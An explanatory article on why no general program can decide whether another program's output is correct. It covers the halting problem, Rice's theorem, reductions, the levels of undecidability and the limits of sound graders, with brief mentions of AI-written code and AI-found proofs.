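# Why no general program can decide whether another program's output is right

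## What it means to decide whether a program's output is right

No program can correctly report, for every program it is given, whether that program's output is right. This is a standard impossibility result in computability theory, the branch of mathematical logic that studies which questions computer programs can answer. It follows from the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops on a given input, which no program can answer correctly in every case. Rice's theorem, from the early 1950s, extends the result from stopping to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

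The theorem rules out a single method that can decide, for every program, whether its output is right. People can still prove that a particular program is right, and they often do. How much the theorem rules out depends on how "program", "right" and "decide" are defined.

### Programs, outputs and specifications

A program is a finite sequence of instructions. It starts from an input, which is a finite piece of data, and if it stops, its output is whatever it has written by then. A correct sorting program given the list 3, 1, 2 stops with the output 1, 2, 3. But a program may never stop. A faulty sorting program, for example, may keep swapping the same two items forever.

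Theorists usually work with Turing machines, which follow a finite table of rules to read and write symbols, one at a time, on an unlimited tape. Sipser explains in *TM Variants, Church-Turing Thesis*, an MIT lecture, that all the reasonable models of general-purpose computation that anyone has proposed are equivalent, as long as memory has no fixed limit. A limit on what Turing machines can do therefore also applies to programs in Python or C.

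A program is text, so another program can take it as input, as compilers and virus scanners do. In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, Turing (1936) made this possible for his machines by giving each one a number that encodes its whole table of rules. A machine that prints 0 and 1 alternately gets a 47-digit number beginning 313325. Turing also described a universal machine, which can carry out any other machine's computation when given that machine's encoded rules.

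Whether an output is right depends on a specification, an exact statement of which outputs count as right for which inputs. For sorting, the output must contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times, in ascending order. If the specification required only ascending order, a program that always returned the empty list would satisfy it. Computer scientists call a program partially correct if it never gives a wrong answer, and totally correct if it also always gives an answer. A sorting program that runs for ever on every list is partially correct, because it never returns anything.

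### Text and behaviour

The textbook *Introduction to Theoretical Computer Science* compares two short C programs. One multiplies its input by 2, and the other starts from zero and uses a loop to add 2 as many times as the input says. They compute the same function for non-negative whole numbers. "Uses a while loop" is true of only one of them, so it is a syntactic property, meaning a property of the program's text. "The output is never smaller than the input" is true of both. It is a semantic property, meaning that it depends only on what a program computes, so all programs with the same behaviour share it. Programs with the same behaviour also fail to stop on the same inputs. For sorting programs, "contains a loop" is syntactic and "always returns a sorted list" is semantic. "Semantic" here concerns only inputs and outputs, not what a human reader takes an output to mean.

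Running time is not a semantic property in this sense. The program with the loop and the one that multiplies compute the same function, but only the one with the loop takes longer as its input grows.

A program can check whether another program contains a loop by reading its text, but the presence of a loop doesn't show whether the program will stop. The same textbook gives a deliberately crude halting tester, which labels any program containing the word "while" or "for" as never stopping. The tester is wrong about almost every sorting program in use, because these programs contain loops and still stop.

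The theorem also requires the property to be non-trivial, meaning that some programs have it and others lack it. "Always returns a sorted list" is one such property. "Either stops on the empty list or doesn't" is trivial because every program has it, so a program that always prints "yes" decides it correctly.

### Deciding and recognising

A decider for a question is a program that always stops and gives the correct yes or no for every case of the question. The question is decidable if a decider for it exists and undecidable otherwise. For example, "Is this list of numbers in ascending order?", whose cases are all the finite lists of numbers, is decidable. A decider compares each number with the next, answers no at the first drop, and answers yes if it reaches the end.

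For some questions, a program can confirm every yes but not every no. A set is recognisable if some program eventually confirms each of its members and never confirms a non-member, though it may run for ever on non-members. For example, the set of all pairs of a program and an input on which that program stops is recognisable. To confirm a pair, a recognising program can run the given program on the given input and answer yes if it stops. However long the given program has run without stopping, that alone doesn't show that it never will.

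Watching for endless repetition fills only part of the gap. If a machine returns to exactly the same state, with the same symbols on its tape, it will repeat itself forever, and another program can detect this. The hard cases, as Hamkins and Nenu point out in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (2024), are programs that run forever without repeating. Their example is a program that searches for larger and larger twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by two. If only finitely many such pairs exist, then after finding the last one the program will keep checking larger numbers, without ever finding another pair or repeating itself.

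### Three questions about right output

Someone who asks whether software can check a program's output may have any of three questions in mind:

1. Will this program give the right output, either on one particular input or on every input?
2. Is this finished output right?
3. Is this finished output right, when the output is itself a program?

The halting argument applies directly to predictions about what a program will do. Suppose we want to predict whether a program will give the right output for one input, and we have another program that can decide whether any given output meets the specification. We can run the first program and check its output, which works whenever the program stops. But a program that has run for a week may still stop tomorrow with the right answer, and no general method can distinguish such programs from ones that will run forever.

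Predictions about every input bring a further difficulty, even when every run ends. For example, a program could take an even number from 4 upwards, try all pairs of smaller primes, and output "yes" if some pair adds up to the number and "no" if none does. Each run stops, and anyone can check the result. The claim that the program outputs "yes" on every input is Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742 and is still unproven.

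A finished output is much easier to check, because the run is over and the output is a finite piece of data that can be compared with the specification. A grader is any program that passes or fails programs or outputs as right or wrong. To grade a sorted list, it can check that the items are in order and that each appears as many times as in the input. It does not need access to the program that produced the list. Grading finished outputs is decidable whenever the specification is decidable.

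But some specifications are undecidable. One example, included in Poonen's (2012) survey *Undecidable problems*, is whether a polynomial equation in several unknowns has a solution in integers. If a program takes such an equation and outputs a solution, a grader can check it by substituting the numbers into the equation. But if the program outputs "no solution exists", no grader can mark that output correctly for all equations. Such a grader could be used to decide the undecidable question by giving it any equation with the output "no solution exists". A pass would mean that the equation has no solution, and a fail would mean that it has one.

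Some programs, such as compilers and language models, output other programs. If someone asks a language model for a sorting program, a grader can check whether the finished text follows the grammar of the programming language or contains a loop. But whether the program sorts correctly depends on what it will do on every list, including lists nobody has tried. Grading that means predicting a program's behaviour, so the halting argument applies in full. A grader can run the program on a hundred test lists and easily check each finished output. Any failure proves the program wrong, but a hundred passes don't prove that it will sort the next list correctly.

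### Why a single case is never undecidable

Only an infinite family of cases can be undecidable. Poonen notes that a single yes-or-no question cannot be undecidable, because some algorithm outputs the correct answer, even if nobody knows which one does. For example, if one program prints "yes" and stops, and another prints "no" and stops, one of the two decides the question.

The same holds for any finite number of cases. *Projected Entangled Pair States* (2018), a physics paper with a short appendix on undecidability, notes that *n* cases have 2ⁿ possible tables of answers, so three cases have eight. For each table there is a program that looks up the answers in it, and exactly one of these programs is right in every case.

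A single case can still be hard to decide. A program can test the even numbers from 4 upward and stop at the first that is not a sum of two primes, so it stops if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025) reports that a Turing machine with only 25 states (the internal settings that its rules refer to) can carry out this search. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the zeros of a function closely tied to the distribution of the primes, can also be encoded as a halting question. *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (2016) presents a 5,372-state machine for this, and later constructions need only 744 states. Either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" decides this case correctly, but knowing which one requires a proof or disproof of the hypothesis.

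Poonen distinguishes this sense of "undecidable" from another that logicians use, in which a single statement is undecidable relative to a system of axioms if the axioms prove neither it nor its negation. The first kind of undecidability leads to the second. Suppose a program can list the axioms, and they prove no false answers about an undecidable family of questions. If the axioms settled every case, a program could decide the family by generating all their proofs one by one until it found a proof of yes or no. The axioms must therefore leave infinitely many cases open, because a program could handle a finite number of exceptions from a table. When the questions are whether programs halt, this means that some programs run for ever although the axioms cannot prove it, and even for these the trivial decider exists.

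A decider can also exist without anyone being able to identify it when the question covers an infinite family of cases. Shiraishi (2026), in *Frustration-freeness is decidable but unprovable*, studied square lattices of quantum particles in which the same interaction rules apply between neighbours everywhere. Physicists call such a system frustration-free if some state of the whole lattice minimises every interaction at once, and the question is whether this holds at all lattice sizes. Shiraishi proved that, for each number *d* of independent basis states per particle, there is a cut-off size such that any system frustration-free at that size is frustration-free at every size. Checking one finite lattice is a finite calculation, so the question is decidable for each *d*, even though infinitely many interaction rules are possible. Yet no algorithm computes a valid cut-off for every *d*. For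 at least one value of *d*, the standard axioms of mathematics, if consistent, cannot prove that any particular number is a valid cut-off.

Calling a question decidable, then, means only that a decider exists, which may be of little use to anyone. Undecidability is therefore a strong claim, because it rules out every decider, including those nobody could ever find or verify.

### From Turing to Rice

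Turing's 1936 paper is the usual reference for the halting problem, although the word "halt" does not appear in it. His machines are meant to print binary digits forever. Turing proved first that no general process can determine whether a given machine does so, and then that none can determine whether a machine ever prints a given symbol. Hamkins and Nenu trace the familiar halting argument to a 1952 book by Stephen Kleene and the name "halting problem" to a 1958 book by Martin Davis. They still think it fair to say that Turing "essentially proved" the result, because the question of whether a machine prints a symbol becomes a question about halting if the machine is made to halt when it prints that symbol.

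Most of the results in Rice (1953), *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, came from Henry Gordon Rice's dissertation at Syracuse University, which the Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Henry G. Rice* page dates to 1951. Rice wrote about the sets of numbers that programs can list, whereas textbooks now use the functions that programs compute. If some of these sets have a property and others lack it, no general method can determine, from a program that lists a set, whether the set has the property. Rice showed that this remains true even if every program in question stops on every input, and remarked that "there will exist special methods for particular functions".

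## The proof, from the halting problem to every property of behaviour

The proof that no program can decide whether another program's output is right starts from the halting problem. A computable translation, called a reduction, turns every question about whether a program halts into a question about whether a program's output is right, with the same answer. A program that could decide whether output is right could therefore also decide halting, which no program can do.

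### Why no program decides halting

Suppose that somebody has written a decider for the halting problem, named `halts`. Given the text of a program *p* and an input *w*, it always stops, and it returns "yes" if *p* stops on *w* and "no" if *p* runs forever. Anyone could then use `halts` as a subroutine in this program:

```
contrary(p):
    if halts(p, p) = "yes":
        loop forever
    else:
        stop
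```

Given the text of a program *p*, `contrary` calls `halts` to check whether *p* would stop when given its own text as input. Then `contrary` does the opposite. A program can take its own text as input, just as a word counter can count the words in its own source code.

Now run `contrary` on its own text. The run begins with the call `halts(contrary, contrary)`, which returns either "yes" or "no":

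- If it returns "yes", `contrary` loops forever on its own text, so the correct answer was "no".
- If it returns "no", `contrary` stops on its own text, so the correct answer was "yes".

Either way `halts` gives a wrong answer, which contradicts the assumption that it is a decider. The rest of `contrary` is only a test and a loop, which every general-purpose programming language has, so `halts` cannot exist.

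The argument also gives a specific case in which any proposed halting decider *G* fails. When *G* replaces `halts` and the resulting program runs on its own text, any answer *G* returns is wrong. If *G* never returns an answer, the program never gets past its first line, so it runs forever and *G* has failed to give the correct answer, "no".

A table shows the same argument from another side. Each row is a program, and each column is a program's text, given as input. The entries here are invented:

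| Program | on the text of A | on the text of B | on the text of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | **stops** | runs forever | stops |
| B | stops | **stops** | runs forever |
| C | runs forever | stops | **runs forever** |
| `contrary` | runs forever | runs forever | stops |

The row for `contrary` reverses the bold entries on the diagonal, so it differs from A's row in the first column, from B's in the second and from C's in the third. If the table continues through all programs, the row for `contrary` differs from every row in it. But if `halts` existed, `contrary` would be a program and would therefore have a row in the table.

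Turing also used a diagonal argument, but he applied it to sequences of digits. If a program could decide whether any given machine prints digits forever, one could list all the machines that do, and then compute a new sequence whose *n*th digit differs from the *n*th digit printed by the *n*th machine. The machine that computed this sequence would print digits forever, so it would have to be on the list, yet its output would differ from that of every machine on the list. Hamkins and Nenu describe this as a computable version of Georg Cantor's proof that no list can contain every infinite sequence of 0s and 1s.

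The British computer scientist Christopher Strachey published the self-referring version in a short letter to *The Computer Journal* (Strachey, 1965). He recalled hearing a proof from Turing in a railway carriage in 1953 and promptly forgetting the details. Strachey's proof uses a routine that takes no input and refers to itself by name. The routine loops forever if the supposed decider predicts that it will terminate, and terminates otherwise. The `contrary` program doesn't need to name itself, because it receives its own text as input.

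The blogger egdaylight recounts that in Volume 8 of the journal, several people, including H. G. ApSimon, disagreed with Strachey's letter. The result itself is not in doubt. In *A Mechanical Proof of the Unsolvability of the Halting Problem*, Boyer and Moore (1982) led a theorem-proving program to a proof of it by suggesting definitions and intermediate lemmas. Their proof is about programs in Pure LISP, a simple programming language, rather than Turing machines.

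### From halting to right output

Choose one input *x* and one right answer *y*. For example, *x* could be the question "What is 2 + 2?" and *y* the answer 4. Suppose that `right_on_x` is a decider that takes the text of any program and returns "yes" if the program answers *x* correctly and "no" if it doesn't.

For any program *M* and input *w*, we can write a new program *P*:

```
P(question):
    run M on w, and discard the result
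    print 4
```

If *M* stops on *w*, then *P* reaches its last line and prints the right answer. If *M* runs forever on *w*, then *P* never prints anything. So *P* is right on *x* exactly when *M* stops on *w*, and we could decide halting as follows:

```
halts(M, w):
    write the text of P, using M and w
    return right_on_x(text of P)
```

This procedure always stops, because it copies *M* and *w* into a template without running *M* or *P*, and `right_on_x` always stops by assumption. It would therefore decide halting, which no program can do, so `right_on_x` cannot exist.

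The argument needs only one input, *x*, and the grader's author may know in advance that the correct answer is 4. The grader may read all of *P*'s text and run for any finite time. The only difficulty is determining whether *P* will ever print 4. A grader that accepts any program and any specification would have to handle this specification too, so it cannot exist either.

The program *P* is always partially correct, because it never gives a wrong answer, whatever *M* does. A grader that checked only for partial correctness could pass every such *P* without revealing anything about *M*. But if the last line prints 5 instead of 4, *P* gives a wrong answer exactly when *M* stops on *w*, so partial correctness is undecidable too.

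If we already know that a program stops on *x*, we can grade its answer by running it. Knowing that a program stops on every input helps much less when the question is whether it is right on every input. Suppose that the specification is to double a whole number, and build this program from *M* and *w*:

```
Q(n):
    run M on w for at most n steps
    if M has stopped:
        return 2n + 1
    else:
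        return 2n
```

*Q* stops on every input, because it runs *M* for only a limited number of steps. If *M* runs forever on *w*, *Q* always doubles correctly. If *M* stops after exactly 5,000 steps, *Q* is right on inputs from 0 to 4,999 and wrong from 5,000 up, so a hundred tests with small numbers would all pass. *Q* is therefore right on every input exactly when *M* never stops on *w*, and a grader that could decide whether *Q* is always right could also decide halting.

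Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, uses a similar program that loops forever where *Q* returns a wrong number. The paper is about a gatekeeper that must decide whether to run programs written by an AI assistant. Pérez-Acle describes the paper's reductions as programs that "first solve this puzzle", meaning that they run another computation to its end, and only then do what the gatekeeper's rule is about.

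### Rice's theorem

We can turn almost any question about a program's behaviour into a question about halting by changing the last line of *P*. Rice's theorem is the precise form of this claim.

Two programs behave the same way if, on every input, either both stop with the same output or both run forever. Write φₚ for the function that a program *p* computes, which has no value on inputs where *p* runs forever. Let *S* be the set of programs with some property. Rice's theorem has two hypotheses:

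- The property is semantic: if φₚ = φ_q, then *p* and *q* are either both in *S* or both outside it.
- The property is non-trivial: at least one program is in *S*, and at least one is not.

If both hold, no program decides membership in *S*.

The proof uses a program called `silent`, which runs forever on every input. Like every program, `silent` either has the property or lacks it.

Suppose that `silent` lacks the property. This is the case for "always returns a sorted list", since `silent` never returns anything. The property is non-trivial, so some program has it. Call that program `good`, and build a program *T* from any *M* and *w*:

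```
T(z):
    run M on w, and discard the result
    return good(z)
```

If *M* stops on *w*, *T* then does what `good` does on every input *z*, and since the property is semantic, *T* has it. If *M* runs forever on *w*, *T* runs forever on every input, as `silent` does, and so lacks the property. Running a decider for the property on the text of *T* would therefore determine whether *M* stops on *w*.

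Now suppose that `silent` has the property. This is the case for "never returns a wrong answer", because a program that never answers is never wrong. Some program, which we call `bad`, lacks the property, and we put it in place of `good` in the last line of *T*. If *M* stops on *w*, *T* behaves the same way as `bad` and lacks the property. If *M* runs forever, *T* behaves the same way as `silent` and has it. A decider for the property would again let us decide halting, with "no" now meaning that *M* stops and "yes" that it runs forever. Since no program decides halting, no program decides the property in either case.

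People sometimes present only the argument with `good`, which leaves out many of the properties that matter most in practice. If we count deleting and printing as part of a program's output, `silent` satisfies both "never deletes a file it shouldn't" and "never prints a customer's password". Pérez-Acle points out that any rule about visible behaviour puts the silent program on one side or the other, and that no checking procedure can confirm every program on that side.

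Rice proved the theorem differently. He asked which properties of sets a program can confirm when it receives a program that lists the set. Suppose at least one set has the property, and some program eventually confirms every program that lists such a set and never confirms any other. Rice proved that the set of all whole numbers from 0 up must then have the property. A decider would let us confirm both the property and its absence. If some sets had the property and others lacked it, the set of all whole numbers would therefore have to both have it and lack it, which is impossible.

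The difference between sets and functions matters for programs that always stop. Rice's result covers these programs because it concerns the whole set of numbers a program lists. No program can decide, for all programs that always stop, whether 7 appears among their outputs, because checking any finite number of inputs leaves infinitely many unchecked. But if the property concerns the output on a single input, running the program gives the answer. The modern version of Rice's theorem, which is about functions, therefore needs to include programs that may run forever.

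### Why the theorem needs both hypotheses

"This program correctly decides the halting problem" is a semantic property that is easy to decide. No program has it, so a grader that always returns "no" is right every time. The same grader works for any specification that no program can meet. The proof of Rice's theorem does not apply here because there is no `good` program to put in the last line of *T*. It also does not apply when every program has the property, because then there is no `bad` program.

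The property "the program's text is shorter than 1,000 characters" is non-trivial but syntactic, and a program can decide it by counting characters. The proof fails for this property because the length of *T* depends on the lengths of *M*, *w* and `good`, and is the same whether or not *M* stops, so it can't be used to decide halting.

A decider can check whether a program stops on input *x* within 1,000 steps by running it for 1,000 steps. This looks more like a property of behaviour, but running time isn't a semantic property, so the proof fails again. Even when *M* stops and *T* returns exactly what `good` returns, *T* takes longer because it has to run *M* first.

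A property that isn't semantic can still be undecidable. One example is "the program executes its 40th line on input *x*". Deleting a useless line can change whether this is true without changing any output, so Rice's theorem doesn't apply. But we can write a program that runs *M* on *w* in its first 39 lines and reaches line 40 only if *M* stops. A decider for the property would then decide halting. Rice's theorem covers a large class of undecidable questions, and we can use reductions to show that others are undecidable too.

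### A program that misbehaves only if Goldbach's conjecture is false

The *M* in these constructions can be any program, including one whose fate nobody knows. A search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture gives a short example:

```
goldbach():
    n = 4
    while n is the sum of two primes:
        n = n + 2
    print "2 + 2 = 5"
```

Each test in the loop takes a finite time, because there are only finitely many pairs of primes below *n* to check. Suppose the specification is that the program never prints a false statement. If the conjecture is true, the loop runs forever and the program meets the specification. If the conjecture is false, the program reaches the smallest counterexample and prints "2 + 2 = 5". In Pérez-Acle's version, the last line "opens the safe", which stands for any action the gatekeeper must prevent.

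Running the program can give an answer only if the conjecture is false, in which case a long enough run would end in the false statement and prove that the program breaks its specification. If the conjecture is true, the run never ends, because there are always more even numbers to test. Nobody knows of a counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸, so the program will look harmless in any test that stops before reaching that number.

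A long run without trouble may not be strong evidence that a program is right, because patterns in the primes can fail very late. The logarithmic integral, a standard estimate of how many primes there are up to a given number, is never below the true count up to 10¹⁹. But mathematicians have proved that it falls below the true count near 1.4 × 10³¹⁶, as plusbeauxjours' fact-checking page *If the Riemann Hypothesis Is Proved, What Changes?* notes. A program that printed a false statement when it first found the estimate too low would run harmlessly past 10¹⁹ and still break its specification later.

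A proof of the conjecture could show that the `goldbach` program never prints its false statement. Suppose one line of the program is changed, so that "the sum of two primes" becomes "the sum of two numbers that each have an odd number of prime factors", counting repeated factors separately. This condition is easier to satisfy, because it allows every prime, which has one prime factor, and also numbers such as 8 (2 × 2 × 2) and 12 (2 × 2 × 3). *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破！*, a Chinese news article from 华尔街见闻, reports that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra proved in 2026 that every even number above 2 satisfies the new condition, and that the proof checker Lean verified the proof. So the changed program will never print its false statement, but whether the original ever will is still unknown.

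Another example is the 744-state machine that halts only if the Riemann hypothesis is false. Running the machine could never show that it runs forever, but a proof can. *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI, reports that an AI system proved the hypothesis in November 2026, and that a human proof emerged while mathematicians were still checking the AI's. According to plusbeauxjours, a computer has checked a proof from that month. Such a proof shows that the machine never halts, but it settles only the programs that depend on that one hypothesis. Rice's theorem rules out a method that would settle every program.

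### Graders that are cleverer, or that learn

The theorem applies to intelligent graders as well as simple ones with fixed rules, because the proof requires only that the decider is a program that always stops and is always right. A trained neural network is also a program. It consists of code and a large table of numbers, and anyone who has both can copy them into `contrary` in place of `halts`. A committee of a thousand graders that vote is a single program too, which runs all thousand and counts the votes.

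The proof applies even to a grader that learns, and so may change its verdict on the same program over time, because at any given moment its code and stored data form a fixed program. If its developers find a case where it fails, they can add the right verdict to its training data or to a list of exceptions. This creates a new grader, and the same construction yields a case where the new grader fails.

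A grader that always returns a verdict must be wrong about infinitely many programs, so developers can never correct all its errors one by one. If it were wrong about only finitely many, adding a finite table of corrections would turn it into a decider, and no decider exists.

A grader that is allowed to abstain need never be wrong, but it is no longer a decider. Random choices do not help a grader that must be right with probability at least two-thirds on every program, because, as Pérez-Acle notes, one could turn it into a decider that uses no randomness. If people correct the grader's verdicts, the theorem still applies to the grader, though it does not by itself limit what the people can do.

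### Programs that do not refer to themselves

The `contrary` program contains a complete copy of the grader it defeats, and its only purpose is to make that grader wrong. A company might reasonably reply that no customer will submit such a program, and that a grader that is right about everything else would be good enough.

Refusing all programs that contain a copy of the grader would not work as a general defence, because a programmer can rewrite the copy in infinitely many ways without changing what it computes. "Computes the same function as this grader" is a semantic property that some programs have and others lack, so by Rice's theorem no program can always distinguish disguised copies from other programs.

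The difficulty remains even for programs with no visible self-reference. No program can decide, for every polynomial equation in several unknowns, whether it has a solution in integers. For each equation, we can write a program that tries all combinations of integers, starting with the smallest, and prints 4 if it finds a solution. Asked "What is 2 + 2?", this program gives the right answer exactly when its equation has a solution. These programs run the same simple search and differ only in the equation. None contains a grader, but a grader that was right about all of them would decide which equations have solutions.

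The self-reference is still there in a sense, because mathematicians prove that the equations are undecidable by showing how to encode the run of any Turing machine in one. Every grader therefore fails on some equation, but a person reading the program would see only an equation and a loop. The `goldbach` program, which Pérez-Acle calls "short, legible, and entirely ordinary", lacks even this indirect self-reference. It shows that a few lines of normal code can be as hard to judge as an open problem in mathematics, but it doesn't prove that any grader must fail, because a single case is never undecidable.

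The company's reply is stronger as a claim about frequency. The theorem guarantees that every grader fails on some program, but it doesn't establish how often customers will submit such programs. Pérez-Acle ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs, and on programs built to defeat a particular checker, and concluded that the obstacle is "adversarial rather than typical". Programs that people write for a purpose are neither random nor usually designed to defeat a grader, so these simulations don't give an error rate for them.

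## Verdicts that remain possible: one-sided answers, abstention and probability

Rice's theorem rules out a grader that always stops and correctly passes or fails every program. Weaker graders are still possible. Some can eventually confirm every correct program but may run forever on incorrect ones, some can do the reverse, and others abstain or make random choices. What a grader can do depends on the question, because some undecidable questions are harder than others. The examples below assume a decidable specification, meaning that a program can check any finished output.

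### What running a program can confirm or refute

A grader can confirm every program that gives a right answer on input *x* the same way it can confirm halting, by running the program. If the program never stops, the grader waits forever.

A grader can refute partial correctness (never giving a wrong answer) whenever it fails, but cannot always confirm it when it holds. The grader can't finish one input before starting the next, because the first run may never end, so in round *k* it runs the program for *k* steps on each of the first *k* inputs. If the program gives a wrong answer on the 40th input after 900 steps, the grader finds it in round 900. If the program is never wrong, the rounds go on forever.

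An undecidable question can have at most one verdict that a program can always confirm. If one program could confirm every yes and another could confirm every no, running the two in alternation would decide the question, because one of them must eventually answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* credits this result to Emil Post in 1944. For halting, the verdict that can always be confirmed is "stops", so no program can confirm every case of running forever.

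For total correctness (a right answer on every input), no program can always confirm either verdict. Two programs show why, when the specification is to double a number:

- The program *Q* from the previous section is always right exactly when *M* runs forever on *w*, so a method that confirmed every right program would confirm every case of running forever.
- Another program first runs *M* on *w* to the end and then returns 2*n*. It fails to be always right exactly when *M* runs forever, so a method that refuted every wrong program would do the same.

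Comparing each of these programs with one that returns 2*n* shows that no program can confirm every case where two programs behave alike, or every case where they differ. A grader can detect a difference by finding an input on which both programs stop with different outputs. But if one program answers and the other runs forever, the grader can't tell whether the second will never answer or is just slow.

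### The levels of undecidability

Logicians measure these differences by writing each question as a formula and counting its quantifiers, the phrases "there is" (∃) and "for every" (∀). Let *R*(*p*, *x*, *t*) mean that program *p* stops on input *x* within *t* steps with a right answer, and let *W*(*p*, *x*, *t*) mean the same with a wrong answer. Both are decidable, because a grader can run *p* for *t* steps and look. The correctness questions then become:

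- *p* gives a right answer on *x*: ∃*t* *R*(*p*, *x*, *t*)
- *p* never gives a wrong answer: ∀*x* ∀*t* not *W*(*p*, *x*, *t*)
- *p* always gives a right answer: ∀*x* ∃*t* *R*(*p*, *x*, *t*)

A formula's level is written Σ (sigma) if the formula starts with ∃ and Π (pi) if it starts with ∀. The subscript counts the alternating blocks of quantifiers. Two ∀s in a row count as one block, because a single number can encode both *x* and *t*. The three formulas are therefore Σ₁, Π₁ and Π₂. Many authors add a superscript 0, as in Σ₁⁰, to show that the variables stand for numbers, not sets of numbers.

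The Σ₁ questions are exactly those for which a program can confirm every yes. Hadzilacos (2025) explains in *The arithmetic hierarchy* that the value that makes a Σ₁ formula true serves as a certificate. For "gives a right answer on *x*", the certificate is the number of steps after which the program stops, and anyone can check it by running the program for that many steps. The Π₁ questions are those for which a program can confirm every no, and the decidable questions are those that are both Σ₁ and Π₁.

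| Question | Form | Level | Can a program confirm every yes? | Can a program confirm every no? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the program give a right answer on *x*? | ∃ | Σ₁ | Yes, by running it | No |
| Does it never give a wrong answer? (partial correctness) | ∀ | Π₁ | No | Yes, by finding a wrong answer |
| Does it always give a right answer? (total correctness) | ∀∃ | Π₂ | No | No |
| Do two programs behave alike? | ∀∃ | Π₂ | No | No |
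| Does any program of a given form always give a right answer? | ∃∀∃ | Σ₃ | No | No |

The last question in the table is about program synthesis, the automatic search for a program that meets a specification. Kim (2024), in *Program Synthesis is Σ₃⁰-Complete*, proved that every other Σ₃ question reduces to it, so it doesn't belong at any lower level. In general, it is harder to decide whether a right program exists than whether a given program is right. If the program has to be right only on a finite list of examples, Kim shows that the question is only Σ₁. A search can then try more and more programs for longer and longer, and stop when one gets every example right.

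Total correctness also becomes easier if we know that the program stops on every input. A grader can then test the inputs one by one and will eventually find any error, so the question drops from Π₂ to Π₁. *Modular Verification of Recursive Programs* (2009) defines partial and total correctness relative to a precondition, which states which inputs count. If only a known, finite list of inputs counts, a grader can confirm total correctness by running the program on all of them.

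The levels differ in difficulty even for a grader with a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that instantly determines whether any ordinary program halts. The grader could decide partial correctness by using the oracle to find out whether a search for a wrong answer ever stops. It could also detect any program that isn't totally correct by going through the inputs in turn, using the oracle to find out whether the program halts on each one and, if so, running it and checking the answer. But it still couldn't decide total correctness. Hadzilacos shows that the usual diagonal argument also applies to machines with an oracle, so machines with a halting oracle can't decide halting for machines that use the same oracle. A stronger oracle would settle that question but leave a harder one open, so the levels continue without end.

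### What a finite record can settle

The Rice–Shapiro theorem describes exactly which semantic properties a program can confirm. A record here is a finite list of inputs and their outputs, such as "3 gives 6, and 5 gives 10". A program matches a record if it gives all the listed outputs, whatever it does on other inputs. A program can confirm a semantic property only if some program can list a set of records such that a program has the property exactly when it matches at least one of these records.

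The converse holds because a grader with such a list can run a program on the inputs in each record and pass the program when it matches a record. The theorem rests on two conditions that any property must satisfy if a program can confirm it.

First, a program can't lose the property by giving extra answers. Suppose *p* has the property, and *q* gives all the same answers as *p* plus some others but lacks the property. We can build a program that runs *p* while also running *M* on *w* in the background. If *p* answers first, the program returns that answer. If *M* stops first, the program switches to *q*. The program behaves like *p* if *M* runs forever and like *q* if *M* stops, so confirming that it has the property would confirm that *M* runs forever.

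Second, if a program has the property, some program that gives only finitely many of its answers must have it too. Suppose that *p* has the property, but no program giving only finitely many of *p*'s answers does. We can then build a program that, on input *n*, runs *M* on *w* for *n* steps, then loops forever if *M* has stopped and otherwise runs *p* on *n*. If *M* runs forever, this program behaves like *p* and has the property. If *M* stops, the program gives only finitely many of *p*'s answers, so it lacks the property. Confirming that the program has the property would again confirm that *M* runs forever.

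"Gives a right answer on *x*" satisfies both conditions, because one right output on *x* is enough to establish it. "Never gives a wrong answer" fails the first condition, because a program that never answers has this property but would lose it if changed to give a wrong answer. "Always gives a right answer" fails the second, because no finite record of outputs covers every input.

The limit applies only to graders that must eventually confirm every program with the property. A grader can still confirm particular programs by finding proofs.

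Pérez-Acle extends the theorem to programs that act before they stop, or that act without ever stopping, as a web server does. The records then list events, such as publishing a value or performing a forbidden operation, as well as final answers. The same two conditions apply, and Pérez-Acle uses them to compare three rules:

- **Safety:** the program never performs a forbidden operation. A grader can confirm every violation by watching for it, but cannot confirm every safe program. This is a Π₁ question.
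- **Response:** the program eventually answers every input, with no deadline and no requirement that the answer be good. A grader cannot always confirm either verdict, because there are always more inputs to try, and a late answer looks the same as no answer. This is a Π₂ question.
- **Confidentiality:** the program publishes the same sequence of values whichever of two secrets it receives. This is also Π₂, and a grader cannot always confirm either verdict.

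A grader can't always confirm a leak by comparing the two published sequences. Consider a program that publishes 0 immediately if the secret is 0, but only after running *M* on *w* if the secret is 1. If *M* stops, the sequences are the same and nothing leaks. If *M* runs forever, the second sequence stays empty, and the missing 0 reveals the secret. A grader that has seen only one of the two 0s can't tell whether the other is late or will never come. Pérez-Acle's definition ignores timing; under a stricter definition that counted delays as leaks, this program would leak in both cases.

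### How much a sound grader must miss

A grader that always returns "don't know" is sound, since it never passes a wrong program, but it is useless. A better grader could search for proofs that a program is right and pass the program if it finds one. For some questions, such as total correctness, no sound grader can pass every right program. Every sound grader then misses infinitely many, because if it missed only finitely many, adding those to it as a list of exceptions would produce a sound grader that passes every right program.

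Pérez-Acle also shows how to construct a program that a given sound grader misses. Suppose the grader passes a program when it finds a certificate that its verifier accepts, and the verifier always stops. Number all possible certificates 0, 1, 2 and so on. If the specification is to double a number, the missed program can look like this:

```
missed(n):
    for c from 0 to n:
        if the verifier accepts certificate c for missed:
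            return 2n + 1
    return 2n
```

The program needs access to its own text. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such programs exist. A related example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is a program that outputs its own code.

Suppose the verifier accepted certificate 70 for `missed`. Then `missed` would return a wrong answer on every input from 70 up, so the grader would have passed a wrong program. A sound grader never does that, so its verifier accepts no certificate for `missed`. Therefore `missed` stops on every input and returns the right answer, 2*n*, but the grader never passes it.

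The text of `missed` consists of the verifier's code and a fixed amount of extra code, so if the verifier is *n* bits long, the missed program is *n* + O(1) bits long. A sound grader with a one-megabyte verifier must miss some right program of about one megabyte. It may also miss much shorter ones, such as a program of a few lines that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, if the conjecture is true and the grader can't find a proof. The result doesn't give the proportion of right programs that a grader misses.

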